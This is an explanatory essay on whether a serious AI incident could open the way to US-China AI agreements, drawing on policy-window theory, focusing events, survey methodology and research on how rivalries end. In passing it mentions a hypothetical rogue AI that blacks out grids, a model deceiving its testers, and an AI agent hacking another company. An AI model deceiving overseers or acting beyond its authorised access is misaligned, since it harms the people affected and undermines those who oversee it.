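# Crises, public opinion and AI agreements between rival states

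## What it means for a crisis to make cooperation between rivals possible

Rival states, meaning states that see each other as lasting military or strategic competitors, sometimes sign agreements after a disaster that they could not reach before it. The Soviet Union and its Western opponents did so within months of the Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986. People who work on AI policy now ask whether a serious AI incident could do the same for the United States and China, because agreement through ordinary negotiation looks unlikely. Chatham House, a London policy institute, judges that progress on binding international rules for AI has stalled, and that a major AI crisis could quickly shift the constraints that hold it back. In September 2026, after several AI incidents that year, the two governments announced the SI Dialogue, a set of talks on the risks and benefits of AI (the US government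 calls AI "super intelligence", or SI). Agreeing on limits or safeguards is much harder than holding talks, and the claim that a crisis would lead to such an agreement depends on several linked claims.

### The chain from event to agreement

The Option Space, a newsletter on AI governance, gives the usual form of the argument. AI risk is abstract, and many policymakers and citizens will struggle to take it seriously until something concrete happens. A warning shot, an AI incident short of catastrophe that makes a larger danger credible, would be such an event, and the urgency of a shared threat would then overcome the political barriers to cooperation. The newsletter's example is a rogue AI system that shuts down electrical grids in several countries for a week.

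Suppose AI causes a blackout in the United States. For it to lead to a lasting agreement with China, people first have to notice the blackout and connect it with AI instead of a storm or a botched software update. They have to fear AI more than they did before. Then they have to accept that their government should deal with China about AI. That step is odd, because a blackout gives American voters no reason to trust Beijing more. Leaders have to act while the public still accepts this, and the agreement has to survive once most people have gone back to worrying about prices.

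Any of these steps can fail even when the earlier ones succeed. With American gun laws, people noticed the problem and wanted action, but leaders did not act. According to Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and "Windows" of Opportunity*, a textbook chapter, support for new laws can spike by up to 20% after a mass shooting, and public interest generally fades within a month. Universal background checks had over 90% support in 2019, but Congress did not enact them.

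If each of the six steps (the event, notice, fear, acceptance, action, survival) had a 70% chance given the ones before it, all six would happen about 12% of the time. The 70% figure is made up, but it shows how the conclusion can be unlikely even when every step is likely.

A president frightened by a classified briefing, however, can open talks even if the polls don't move. The Option Space's version of the argument allows for this, since it describes policymakers and the public recognizing the danger together. An agreement can therefore follow a crisis that doesn't shift public opinion, but public opinion would not be its cause.

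### Fear, warmth and support for an agreement

Discussions of how a crisis makes cooperation between rivals possible tend to confuse three attitudes: fear of the hazard (here, AI), favourability towards the rival, and support for a specific agreement with it. Favourability is the share of people who say they have a good opinion of another country.

Dana, an invented respondent, answers on a scale from 0 to 10. She rates her fear of AI at 9 and her warmth towards China at 2. She gives 8 to an incident channel, an agreed line through which the two governments would warn each other of serious AI incidents, because a warning takes little effort and she would want one. She gives 3 to a treaty that limits how powerful an AI system either country may build, because she expects China to cheat. Her neighbour Luis rates his warmth towards China at 8. He barely thinks about AI and rates his fear of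 it at 2. He gives the incident channel 3 because he can't see what there would be to warn about.

Dana supports the incident channel but not the treaty. A pollster who measured only her fear would wrongly count her as a likely supporter of the treaty, and one who measured only her opinion of China would wrongly count her as an opponent of the channel. She can want a warning from China without liking it, so a crisis could make an agreement popular while favourability stays very low.

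Fear can also raise or lower support for an agreement. If the blackout took Dana's fear from 6 to 9, her support for the treaty might well drop, because frightened people may want their own country to have the strongest AI systems. A claim that fear leads people to accept an agreement therefore needs its own evidence, for each agreement.

### Policy windows

Experts usually know about a hazard long before leaders act on it. The standard account of what changes in between is *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon's study of how issues reached the US federal government's attention. Kingdon started from an older model of organisations as "garbage cans", in which problems and solutions exist separately and people look for problems to attach their favoured solutions to.

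Kingdon's model has three such streams. The problem stream holds the issues that compete for policymakers' attention. The policy stream holds the proposals that specialists have worked up. The politics stream covers who is in office, what interest groups want, and the "national mood", which *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) defines as elected officials' perception of what the public wants. This definition adds a step to the chain above, because public opinion affects what officials do only through their reading of it. In this model, officials can respond strongly to a change in opinion that they only imagine, and a real change has no effect if they miss it.

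When the three streams meet, a policy window opens, a short period when a politically blocked decision becomes possible. Someone still has to join the streams, and Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. He compared them to "surfers waiting for the big wave". Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success* interprets this as a sign that their surroundings matter more than their skill.

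The policy stream moves more slowly than the others. Kingdon, in a passage reprinted in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can As a Model of Policy Making*, describes a long "softening up" in which specialists float ideas, draft bills, take in the reactions and try again, often for years. Attention shifts much faster. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) conclude that advocates may need to have solutions ready before policymakers turn to the problem, and that most policy windows close before anyone uses them.

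The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 shows how the model applies to AI. The chatbot drew 100 million users in two months, and The Option Space treats its release as a window. Thousands of researchers signed open letters, legislators amended the EU's AI Act, and several countries set up AI safety institutes. During this window, governments agreed with one another only on non-binding declarations, such as the one from the British summit at Bletchley Park. In Kingdon's terms, a plausible explanation is that Europe already had a proposed law to amend, while governments had no comparable proposal for an international agreement.

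Kingdon was describing a single government, but an agreement between rivals requires policy windows to be open in both countries at once, with compatible proposals. Washington and Beijing each have their own problems, proposals and politics, so an incident that hurts only Americans may open a window in Washington but not in Beijing. This is one reason Chatham House considers crises that harm all major powers more likely to lead to cooperation.

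The model can be applied to foreign policy. Haacke (2021), in *Foreign policy entrepreneurs, policy windows, and ‘pragmatic engagement’*, used it to study the Obama administration's 2009 turn towards military-run Myanmar, and argued that such windows depend on their context, including geopolitical pressure and how contested the existing policy is. Geopolitical pressure makes up most of the context for policy towards China.

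The looseness of the model is a more serious worry. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, count 334 articles that applied it between 2014 and 2022, and report the complaint that researchers use its terms without agreeing on their definitions. A historian can look back after any agreement and find a window. The word explains something only if there is evidence of the window apart from the agreement itself, such as officials reopening a proposal they had rejected a month earlier.

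### Focusing events

A crisis enters Kingdon's model through the problem stream. Kingdon wrote that problems "need a little push", which a disaster can provide. A sudden, visible and harmful event that draws public and official attention to a problem is called a focusing event. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues find Kingdon's own definition imprecise and prefer the one that the political scientist Thomas Birkland proposed in 1997. Birkland defines a focusing event as sudden and relatively rare. It does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm, the harm falls or could fall on a definable area or community, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time.

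The week-long blackout meets all of these conditions. A gradual rise in AI-assisted fraud is neither sudden nor rare. A company's report that one of its models deceived its testers is harder to classify, because it reveals possible future harm but involves no victims or specific place, and regulators may have known for weeks before the public did. Many events that people in AI safety would call warning shots look more like that report than like the blackout.

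Birkland wrote of *potential* focusing events because nobody can know in advance how much attention an event will attract. Attention also doesn't guarantee that governments will learn from an event. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues found that COVID-19 didn't meet the definition of a focusing event, since the pandemic was neither sudden nor geographically isolated, and experts had expected something like it. It still took over the agendas of the US Congress and the news media, but by early 2021 the researchers saw no robust learning from it that governments could apply to similar hazards.

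What follows a crisis depends partly on how groups fight over it. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most focusing events changed which issues dominated their policy field, and that organised groups often tried to expand or contain the issue. The Exxon Valdez oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings have repeatedly drawn attention but have not often changed policy, which DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues attribute to how conflictual the issue is, as each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem. They also cite research suggesting that one-off events tend not to create opportunities for policy change, and that experience of the same problem has to accumulate first. If that holds for AI, the first serious incident may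 matter less than later ones.

### How to measure an opinion shock

An opinion shock is a sudden change in public attitudes that follows an event, measured against attitudes before it. Suppose a poll in the week after a blackout finds that 62% of Americans fear AI. That poll alone can't show a change, because the figure might have been 62% the month before, or 70%. Measuring the change also requires a poll from before the event. Asking people afterward whether the event made them more worried doesn't solve the problem, because their answers may reflect how they feel about the event rather than how their views have changed.

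Bertoli, Jakli and Pascoe (2026), in *Analyzing the impact of events through surveys*, set out formally what a researcher would like to know. For each person $i$ it is the gap between two answers to the same question:

$$\tau_i = y_i(\text{event}) - y_i(\text{no event})$$

Nobody can observe the second answer, because in the actual world the event happened. The usual substitute is the average answer from a survey before the event. That substitute can be off for four reasons, and the errors add up:

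$$\text{Bias} = B_{\text{people}} + B_{\text{time}} + B_{\text{anticipation}} + B_{\text{misreporting}}$$

The people who answer the second survey may differ from those who answered the first, and something else may have changed between the two surveys. Some respondents may have seen the event coming, and the event may make people more or less candid.

It is easy to underrate how much a survey's result depends on who answers it. Suppose 70% of people who follow the news closely fear AI, compared with 40% of everyone else. If the first survey has equal numbers of each, the result is 55%. After the blackout, people who follow the news are more willing to respond and make up 60% of the second survey, so the result is 58%. Fear of AI appears to have risen three points, although nobody has changed their mind.

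The main method is to repeat a poll with the same wording, which can show how far national opinion moved and, if the polls continue, how long the change lasted. The wording has to stay fixed because "Are you worried about AI?" and "Could AI cause a catastrophe?" will get different answers on the same day. Pollsters often set quotas for traits such as age and sex to make the samples from before and after an event match. Bertoli and colleagues prove that quotas can make the comparison less accurate, since the errors that a quota removes may have been cancelling out errors that it leaves in. A rolling cross-section, where chance decides the date on which each person gets the survey, is better. It narrows the problem of mismatched samples to people who would answer before the event but not after it, or the reverse.

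A panel survey puts the same questions to the same people twice. Unlike two separate samples, it can show who changed and whether the people who became more afraid also became more supportive of an agreement. However, the first interview may affect the second. Some respondents repeat their earlier answers, which hides real changes in opinion. Others form an opinion because they were asked for one, which is more likely on subjects they had hardly considered, surely including most possible AI agreements with China. Leaving months between the interviews weakens both effects but gives other events more time to change opinions.

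Sometimes an event happens in the middle of a survey. Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández explain in *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design* how to use this as a natural experiment, with people interviewed before the event serving as the control group for people interviewed after it. This works if interview dates are as good as random and nothing but the event separates the two groups. Interviewers who finish one region before starting on the next violate the first condition. If fear of AI is already rising steadily, the second condition fails, and an event on almost any date in the survey will seem to have caused a jump. The timing of an event can also be deliberate, because a company may choose to disclose an incident on a day when the public is paying attention to something else.

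Even a clean natural experiment measures the combined effect of an event and the reactions to it. Within hours of an attack or accident, the government makes statements, the opposition decides whether to back it, and the news media settle on a tone. Muñoz and colleagues call these reactions collateral events and warn that the estimate includes their effects. This problem matters especially for relations between rivals. If a president blames China for a blackout on the first evening, that is an elite cue, a signal from a trusted leader or party from which citizens take their own position. Researchers can't use the survey to separate the cue's effect from the blackout's. Muñoz and colleagues suggest averaging over several events of the same kind, but serious AI incidents may be too few and too different from one another for that.

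A survey experiment can separate the effects of different features of a crisis. The researcher describes a real or invented incident and randomly assigns respondents to different versions, such as one in which an American company is at fault and one in which a Chinese laboratory is, while a control group reads neither. Because assignment is random, differences between the groups' answers can be attributed to the text. This is the best tool for finding out why fear might or might not turn into support for an agreement. It gives little evidence of whether a real incident would reach people amid other news, or whether the effect would last until the following week. Natural experiments are stronger on these questions, as Muñoz and colleagues note, because researchers didn't create the event.

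All of these methods except survey experiments need someone to have asked the relevant question before the event. Pollsters regularly ask about fear of AI and favourability towards China, so earlier data on both probably exist. Earlier data on support for a specific agreement are usually missing, because few pollsters ask about an agreement that nobody has yet proposed.

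## The case that a crisis can open the way to agreement

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) make the fullest argument that a crisis could produce international rules for AI. They explain Chatham House's judgement that progress has stalled, arguing that better summits and clearer principles won't fix the problem because the governments that would have to agree want incompatible things. They expect rapid progress only "when the costs of inaction become too great".

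### Why ordinary negotiation has stalled

The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, so it gains little from a treaty that binds them. China can't accept inspections that would show outsiders its training processes or the weights of its models (the numbers a model learns in training, which are enough to run a copy of it). Leaders in both countries also see AI as a contest whose winner would gain a permanent advantage. Under a treaty without inspections, each side would have to trust the other to comply, at risk to its own security.

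Wilkinson and colleagues don't think international institutions can fill the gap. The UN works by consensus, so its texts tend towards what the least willing member will sign. Regulators lack the money and staff to check what companies tell them. The British government gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, while industry estimates put the 2026 capital spending of the biggest cloud companies at $527 billion. Governments also disagree about what AI systems can do and whose tests to believe, which makes it hard to agree on the risks and even harder to agree on limits.

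The SI Dialogue, announced six months after the paper came out, doesn't refute this, because the two sides can talk without opening their laboratories.

### How a crisis could break the deadlock

On this account, governments have more reason to act after a crisis. In a normal year, the harm from unregulated AI is uncertain and lies in the future, whereas a limit immediately costs particular companies money, and those companies lobby against it. After a week without electricity, every minister can see the harm from doing nothing.

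A crisis also changes who decides. A proposal normally has to get past many veto points, such as a legislative committee or a reluctant ministry, where someone can stop it. When a decision has to come within days, officials or technical experts gain temporary authority to bypass them. The veto points return once attention moves on and the usual interests recover.

The financial crisis of 2007–08 is the strongest example in the case that a crisis can open the way to agreement. More than $2 trillion in asset value disappeared, and banks failed in many countries at once. The US Federal Reserve and Treasury used extraordinary powers, the G20 became the main forum for economic coordination, and a new Financial Stability Board replaced a weaker body. The Basel III rules on bank capital also came out of the crisis, and both China and the United States follow them.

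Wilkinson and colleagues think that whether a crisis opens the way to agreement depends on four factors. Framing is how people understand the event, for instance as one company's failure or as a danger that several countries share. Legitimate authority means that somebody can make decisions quickly and that others accept them. Existing pathways are the laws, forums and emergency procedures that turn a decision into action. Crises speed these up but rarely create them, so they want governments to draft agreements in advance. Aligned incentives mean that enough governments and companies still gain from the new rules after the emergency to keep them in place.

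COVID-19 was large and urgent enough that it should have produced cooperation. The official death toll is more than 7 million, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19.2 million to 36.3 million. Yet governments quarrelled over where the virus came from, competed for vaccines, and worked through a World Health Organization that couldn't enforce anything. One paper concludes that crises with a disputed origin and somebody to blame are among the least likely to end in agreement. An AI incident that starts in one country's laboratory could easily have both features.

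Their remaining case is WannaCry, malicious software that locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017 and demanded payment to release them. It badly disrupted British hospitals, and Britain later reorganised its response to cyberattacks. The attack led to very little international governance because no institution had jurisdiction. Wilkinson and colleagues credit it with clarifying that states shouldn't target services such as healthcare. But the UN norms they point to date from as early as 2015, two years before WannaCry, and governments later reaffirmed them. The attack may have strengthened an existing rule, but it can't have created it.

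These cases are better evidence that crises change domestic policy and technical regulation than that they lead rivals to agree. None of the three involved two military competitors limiting a technology they were racing to build. The conventions that followed Chernobyl come closer because Cold War opponents signed them, but they dealt with reactor accidents and did not limit nuclear arsenals.

The argument about vetoes also has a gap, because emergency authority in Washington can't overcome a refusal in Beijing. This hardly mattered in 2008, because all the major economies were losing money at once and wanted similar things. An AI crisis would have to align the two governments' interests in the same way before concentrated authority could help, so the fourth factor probably matters more between rivals than the other three.

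### What a warning shot would have to show

Many people who work on preventing an AI catastrophe hope that a smaller event, a warning shot, could open the way to agreement. The more careful among them add that nobody should try to cause one and that no strategy should depend on one.

To open the way to agreement, a crisis would have to be severe and also show that the danger comes from how developers build advanced AI in general, and so could recur with another company's system in another country. If the rogue system in the blackout example came from an American laboratory, and investigators traced its behaviour to a bug in that laboratory's code, the sensible response would be to fix the bug and fine the company, and China would have no reason to be involved. If the investigators instead found no bug, and the system had been trained by the usual methods, which Chinese laboratories also use,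 Beijing would have its own reason to want limits.

People also have to feel the harm. When an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, most people could treat it as a matter between two technology firms. The same intrusion at a hospital or an airport would have affected people who never read technology news.

After a crisis, several parties would have reasons to limit the lessons drawn from it. If thousands of businesses already depend on the system that failed, switching it off is expensive, and they will prefer a quick patch. The developer often holds the best evidence and has the most to lose by publishing it. If a laboratory gets an alarming test result, outsiders will not know about it until the laboratory reports it.

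Even a clear demonstration of danger doesn't settle what governments should do. If conclusive evidence showed that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, governments might agree to stop experiments that make viruses spread more easily. Or they might expand their own programmes, because the accident had shown how powerful the technique was, and keep them more secret. An AI system that can black out several countries could prompt either reaction, since it looks like a weapon as well as a hazard.

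Others think that governments may act without any warning shot. They argue that politicians could wait for a disaster before acting on unsafe drugs or pollution because their own lives weren't at risk. Advanced AI, they say, threatens leaders along with everyone else, so leaders who understood the danger would treat it as they treat a hostile power. Their favoured precedent is nuclear weapons, whose destructive potential governments recognised before anyone had detonated one. But recognising that potential led governments to build the weapons, and although the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted disarmament after 1945, they couldn't agree on how to do it.

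### What has ended earlier rivalries

Political scientists have tested a broader form of the idea on conflicts between states since 1816. A small number of pairs of states account for most international conflict, and researchers have studied why conflict between some of them eventually ends. They define an enduring rivalry as a pair of states that repeatedly confront each other militarily over a long period. One widely used dataset requires five military disputes over 25 years, all connected by the same issue. Diehl and Goertz, in *War and Peace in International Rivalry*, identify 1,166 rivalries since 1816 and class 63 of them as enduring, including the one between the United States and the Soviet Union.

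Rival states usually treat each other much as they did the year before. Goertz and Diehl (1995), in *The Initiation and Termination of Enduring Rivalries*, proposed that only a dramatic change in the relationship's environment, which they call a political shock, breaks this pattern. They counted five kinds of shock: world wars, territorial changes, shifts in the international distribution of power, civil wars and national independences. They compared the dates of these shocks with the dates on which enduring rivalries began and ended, then used event history analysis, which estimates how the chance of an event, such as a rivalry ending, changes with circumstances.

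They found shocks to be a "modest necessary condition" for rivalries to begin and to end, with the strongest effects from world wars, civil wars and independences. This means that rivalries seldom end without a shock, but most shocks may still end no rivalry. Independence probably explains why rivalries begin better than why they end. In *A Theory of Shock and Rivalry*, Mansour and Thompson summarise the research as finding that new states come into existence with disputed borders, and the disputes turn into rivalries.

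A shock alone doesn't explain why two enemies would sign an agreement. *How Rivalries End* (Rasler, Thompson and Ganguly, 2013) examines 32 attempts to calm rivalries in ten trouble spots, from Egypt and Israel to the two Koreas, and finds a pattern in the successful ones. A shock overcomes the inertia of existing policy. Leaders then come to see the rival as less of a threat or competitor. One side sends a conciliatory signal and the other responds positively. Finally, both sides keep working to avoid conflict after hostilities have ended. Without that continued effort, the old hostility can return.

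Agreement can come slowly after a crisis. It took two wars to move both Egypt and Israel toward peace, because the first moved only Egypt. Cox (2010), in *Why Enduring Rivalries Do—or Don't—End*, traces how defeat in the Six Day War of 1967 and trouble at home allowed President Nasser of Egypt to remove hardliners who rejected any negotiation with Israel. Israel didn't respond to Egypt's overtures, and changed course only after the war of October 1973. It won that war, but the strength of the Arab armies surprised its officials, and several years of economic problems began at about the same time. Two disengagement agreements followed, then the Camp David Accords and the peace treaty of 1979.

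In *Shocks, Expectancy Revision, and the De-escalation of Protracted Conflicts*, Rasler (2000) tested an earlier version of the model on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict from 1979 to 1998. Its key variables also included policy entrepreneurs and pressure from third parties. The United States and China have many policy entrepreneurs, but it is much harder to think of a third party strong enough to press them both.

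Some of this research concerns shocks other than war. *Political Shocks and the Deescalation of Protracted Conflicts*, a 2001 book chapter on the same conflict, includes economic crises, the loss of foreign aid and the "withdrawal of societal support for existing policies" among the shocks that have helped, and traces the Oslo Accords of 1993 partly to such shocks. The withdrawal of societal support is the closest this literature comes to an opinion shock. In *The politics of peace*, an MIT dissertation, Clary finds that economic crises give leaders a reason to conciliate their rivals, but that this reason loses its force when the leaders face veto players, people within their own government who can block a decision. This supports half of the Chatham House argument, since crises do push leaders towards rivals, but it is a problem for the other half, since veto players can apparently survive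 a crisis well enough to stop them.

### How far the history carries over to AI

World wars and civil wars were far larger than any AI incident so far, and even a week-long blackout should not be expected to have the effects of the Second World War. People who think a crisis can help can reasonably reply that they are hoping for a smaller result, for which a smaller shock might be enough. Rivalry research explains how enemies stop being enemies, whereas the United States and China could set up an incident channel, or even limit certain AI systems, and remain rivals. The conventions that followed Chernobyl, for example, were agreed while the Cold War was still going on. But if an AI agreement is a different kind of outcome from the end of a rivalry, the statistics on rivalries are little help in estimating how likely it is.

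The difference also affects the second step in Rasler and colleagues' sequence. In their successful cases, leaders changed their minds about the rival, whereas an AI incident would mainly change minds about AI. That might be enough for the two sides to set up a channel for communicating about incidents, but their distrust of each other would still be an obstacle to a treaty limiting AI systems.

Timing raises a separate difficulty. Researchers have to decide how long after a shock they will still give it the credit for a rivalry's end, and a generous allowance catches coincidences. If shocks arrive at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ a year, the probability that at least one fell within the previous $w$ years is

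$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda w}$$

Suppose that shocks have no effect on rivalries and that two occur in an average decade. If researchers count any shock in the ten years before a rivalry ended, they will find that 86% of rivalries ended after a shock. If they count only shocks in the last two years, the figure drops to 33%. This example is invented, but Cox complains that in the actual literature, too, changing the time frame can lead to contradictory conclusions.

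To avoid counting coincidences as successes, researchers usually use event history analysis to compare years that follow a shock with years that don't. This doesn't correct for a badly chosen time frame, and other causes may still be at work. A war often brings down a government, and the new government may make peace for reasons of its own. Bennett's *Integrating and testing models of rivalry duration* (1998) therefore tested shocks alongside security concerns, regime change, democracy and the importance of the disputed issue, on 63 enduring rivalries. According to Cox, Bennett found regime change to be one of the most significant influences on whether a rivalry ended. If that is right, changes of government account for part of the apparent effect of shocks, and an AI incident probably wouldn't bring about such a change in Beijing.

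Studying only the agreements can exaggerate how often crises lead to them. Suppose rivals reached ten agreements, nine of them after a crisis. That would be strong evidence that crises help if there had been about ten crises. If there had been two hundred, fewer than one in twenty would have been followed by an agreement. Histories that start from the agreements and work backwards leave out the other 191 crises. Cox makes the same criticism of case studies of how wars begin and end, most of which leave out the occasions when peace didn't come.

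This criticism applies less to the better studies. Wilkinson and colleagues chose cases with varied responses and included COVID-19 as a failure. Rasler and colleagues studied 32 attempts to make peace, some of them in rivalries that remain unresolved, such as the one between the Koreas. Ravi notes in *Line of (No) Control* that they also tested their theory on India and Pakistan from 1947 to 2010. The two countries fought several wars in that period and were still rivals at the end of it. However, a list of attempts to make peace still leaves out the crises that led to no such attempt.

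Cox compared pairs of rivalries that faced similar conditions but ended differently. In the 1920s, Peru settled its dispute with Chile but not its dispute with Ecuador, which lasted into the 1990s. Peru and Ecuador had both suffered setbacks at home and abroad, and Ecuador began to soften its position. But Peru had already obtained much of the land it wanted through an agreement with Colombia, so it had little reason to bargain. Cox concludes that a leadership changes its policy towards a rival only after failing both at home and abroad, and that even when both sides change, they may find no terms that suit them. An AI blackout might count as a domestic failure, but it is less clear that it would convince American or Chinese leaders that their policy towards each other had failed.

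Mansour and Thompson offer a more modest version of the claim that fits this record better. They define a shock as an abrupt and significant change to a system, and they say it need only create some potential for change: "Whether actors jump through the windows is another matter." They also expect several shocks in quick succession to have more effect than one. Between 1988 and 1991, the Iran-Iraq War ended, the leadership changed in both Iran and Saudi Arabia, the Cold War ended and the Gulf War began, and the Iranian-Saudi rivalry moved towards a temporary détente. In their theory, a shock can calm a rivalry by making an old threat seem less important, but it can also start or inflame one by introducing a new threat.

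Wilkinson and colleagues would accept much of this criticism. They call their approach "explicitly second-best" and say that agreement before any disaster would be preferable. Their case doesn't require crises to produce agreement often, because they think ordinary negotiation has almost no chance of producing binding rules. If they are right, even a one-in-twenty chance that a crisis leads to agreement would justify some preparation. It wouldn't justify putting off negotiations now, and their evidence that such negotiations can't succeed is largely the state of politics in early 2026.

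## The case against counting on a crisis

Preparing for a crisis makes sense only if a crisis raises the chance of an agreement. Critics doubt that it does, for four reasons. Each concerns a different step between the crisis and the agreement, so a reader can accept one and reject the others.

### Crises speed up cooperation that has already begun

Ilan Kelman has spent more than two decades studying disaster diplomacy, or whether disasters bring hostile parties to cooperate. In *Disaster Diplomacy* (2012), he concluded that disasters don't create new diplomacy between enemies, although they can speed up diplomacy that already has some other basis. According to the Disaster Diplomacy project's website, a disaster can spur on talks for weeks or months between enemies who already have trade links, cultural ties or secret negotiations. Over years, a change of leader, distrust or an old grievance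 matters more. Some disasters make the conflict worse.

The Indonesian government and militants in the province of Aceh started peace talks on 24 December 2004, two days before the tsunami struck, and signed a deal the following August. Kelman points out this timing in *Does Disaster Diplomacy Improve Inter-State Relations?*, a 2014 article for the website E-International Relations, and it makes the deal weaker evidence against him than it seems. He grants that the disaster gave the talks room to succeed, and that nobody can know whether they would have worked without it, since many earlier attempts had failed.

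The same tsunami hit Sri Lanka, which was also in a civil war. Quarrels over who received aid made the conflict worse. Voters elected a hard-line president in November 2005, and the army ended the war by force in 2009. Kelman argues that the parties had reasons to keep fighting that the tsunami didn't change. Some drew personal power from the conflict, and some feared that dealing with the other side would make that side look legitimate.

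Kelman thinks disasters are not a high political priority. Cuba refused American aid during a drought in 1998, and the United States refused offers from Cuba, Venezuela and Iran after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Earthquakes in Iran never improved its relations with the United States, as Kelman and JC Gaillard wrote in The Korea Times (2012). Public enthusiasm can even hinder diplomacy. After the 1999 earthquakes in Greece and Turkey, popular pressure for friendship nearly derailed the careful approaches that leaders had begun before the disasters. This counts against expecting public pressure to produce an agreement on AI.

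Other researchers are more optimistic about the effects of disasters. Akcinaroglu, DiCicco and Radziszewski (2011), in *Avalanches and Olive Branches*, studied earthquakes in two enduring rivalries, Greece–Turkey and India–Pakistan. They found that public compassion can create audience costs, the political damage leaders suffer at home for staying hostile. Routine violence between communities weakens the effect, which helps to explain why the two rivalries turned out differently. Lawfare's *How Climate Change and Natural Disasters Provide Opportunities for Conflict Resolution* describes a more practical mechanism, in which a disaster can leave the warring parties less able to fight and people who might spoil peace talks less active.

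Kelman's thesis is also hard to test, because trade and cultural ties count as a prior basis and nearly every pair of states has some. The United States and China had many such ties before any AI incident, and since September 2026 they have also had the SI Dialogue. So on Kelman's terms, a crisis could speed up whatever the two governments were already discussing. He admits that it is hard to say where the analysis of a case should start, and that unsearched archives may hold a counterexample.

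Another problem with applying the thesis to AI is that an AI incident would concern the same subject the two governments need to negotiate. An earthquake has nothing to do with a border dispute, so two enemies may help each other after one and still disagree about the border. The Chernobyl conventions are closer to the AI case, since a reactor accident led to agreements about reactor accidents, although Chatham House attributes them partly to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which already existed as a place to negotiate. Kelman does discuss one hazard that was also the subject of the talks, climate change. By 2014, twenty years of UN meetings had produced no lasting and binding agreement on it, but climate change is gradual, so it is weak evidence of what a sudden shock can do.

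The effect's short life matters less for agreements that leaders can sign within weeks. Once signed, an agreement may outlast the mood that made it possible. The peace in Aceh was still holding ten years later. Washington and Beijing could plausibly set up an incident channel within weeks. A treaty limiting AI systems, with inspections, would probably take years to negotiate, and by then Kelman's "non-disaster factors" would matter more than the crisis.

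### A crisis can turn people against the rival

Suppose investigators trace the week-long blackout to a system from a Chinese laboratory. Dana, who already felt little warmth towards China, would probably feel less, and she might also want the United States to build stronger AI systems to protect its grid. *Warning shots*, a 2026 essay whose author favours more caution on AI, concedes that a crisis can have this effect, citing Sputnik, the Soviet satellite whose 1957 launch led the United States to speed up its research. A warning about AI could help people who want to win a race against China as easily as people who want to slow down.

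Statistical evidence suggests that disasters make rivals more aggressive. In *Disasters and the dynamics of interstate rivalry*, Lee, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) used data from 1900 to 2010 to estimate how long pairs of rivals went between militarised disputes, and found that sudden disasters shortened the interval. They argue that a leader who handles a disaster badly risks losing office, and so has a reason to distract the public with a more aggressive foreign policy. The effect was most common where rivals had serious unrest at home and several rivalries at once.

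A president who had failed to regulate the company behind a blackout would have a similar motive to talk about China. But Lee and colleagues measured disputes, and rivals can have a dispute and still sign an agreement. The research on disasters is also mixed. In *De-escalation and Diplomacy*, Ide, Hayes and colleagues (2025) complain that it has focused on how disasters raise the risk of conflict. They argue that disasters can also lower that risk in the Indo-Pacific, at least temporarily.

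An accident can also look like an attack. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that governments may increasingly see AI failures as signs of hostile intent, because it is hard to tell what went wrong inside an opaque system that acts on its own. If the power fails during a confrontation over Taiwan, officials may have only hours to decide whether the cause was an accident or an attack. The public may have made up its mind by then, even if officials reach the right answer.

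A race can also continue after an incident in which the rival played no part. In July 2026, the same month Chatham House wrote about the Hugging Face hack, a Chinese laboratory announced Kimi K3, a model that could compete with the latest American ones. According to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), discussion in both Beijing and Washington focused on who was winning and by how much.

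Supporters of the crisis argument can answer that fear of a rival's technology is a normal reason to seek limits on it. If a Chinese system can black out American cities, the United States has an interest in restricting Chinese systems, and China is unlikely to agree unless American systems are restricted too. The United States and the Soviet Union set up hotlines and signed arms control agreements without trusting each other. Tsinghua CISS cites that history in recommending that countries start with narrow cooperation where the risks are clearly shared.

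But the system's origin creates a dilemma. If it came from a Chinese laboratory, Americans would have a reason to want limits on China but less reason to believe that China would respect them. If it came from an American laboratory, they would have less reason to blame China or to involve it. An incident that harmed both countries and left neither obviously at fault would avoid this problem, but nobody can choose what kind of incident occurs.

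Experiments on the question are few and mostly tiny. In *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, 42 members of an online community interested in AI risk estimated how likely the United States and China were to take four cooperative steps. About half first imagined being an American president who learns of a Chinese AI breakthrough, and they seem to have given higher estimates. But participants were predicting what governments would do, not saying what they themselves wanted. A similar scenario put to about 40 Americans did not significantly change their attitudes to cooperation, though samples of this size could detect only a very large effect.

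An older experiment by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, is slightly more reassuring. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that messages about AI competition mostly did little to change Americans' preferences. The exception was a message on the dangers of an arms race, which led to a 27% drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. The survey predates ChatGPT, and reading a paragraph is a weak substitute for living through a crisis such as a blackout.

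### The public may not be the obstacle

The argument that a crisis will shift public opinion assumes that opinion is what stands in the way of an agreement, and some evidence suggests it isn't. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey that asked people in seven countries how far they agreed that AI requires regulation. Support was highest in China, Britain and the United States, and lowest in South Africa and India, where it was still substantial. Neither political ideology nor trust in government made much difference to people's answers.

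If the public already accepts action, increasing public support achieves little. In the earlier example of six steps with a 70% chance each, a crisis led to a lasting agreement about 12% of the time. If public acceptance were already certain, the chance would be about 17%, and raising it further would depend on the other five steps, including whether leaders act.

Several writers see governments and companies as the obstacle to an agreement. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, writing in China-US Focus in March 2026, argues that both governments understand the risks of AI but don't trust each other to show restraint. Each first asks whether a proposal would help the other side. A frightening incident would teach them more about risks they already understand without building trust between them.

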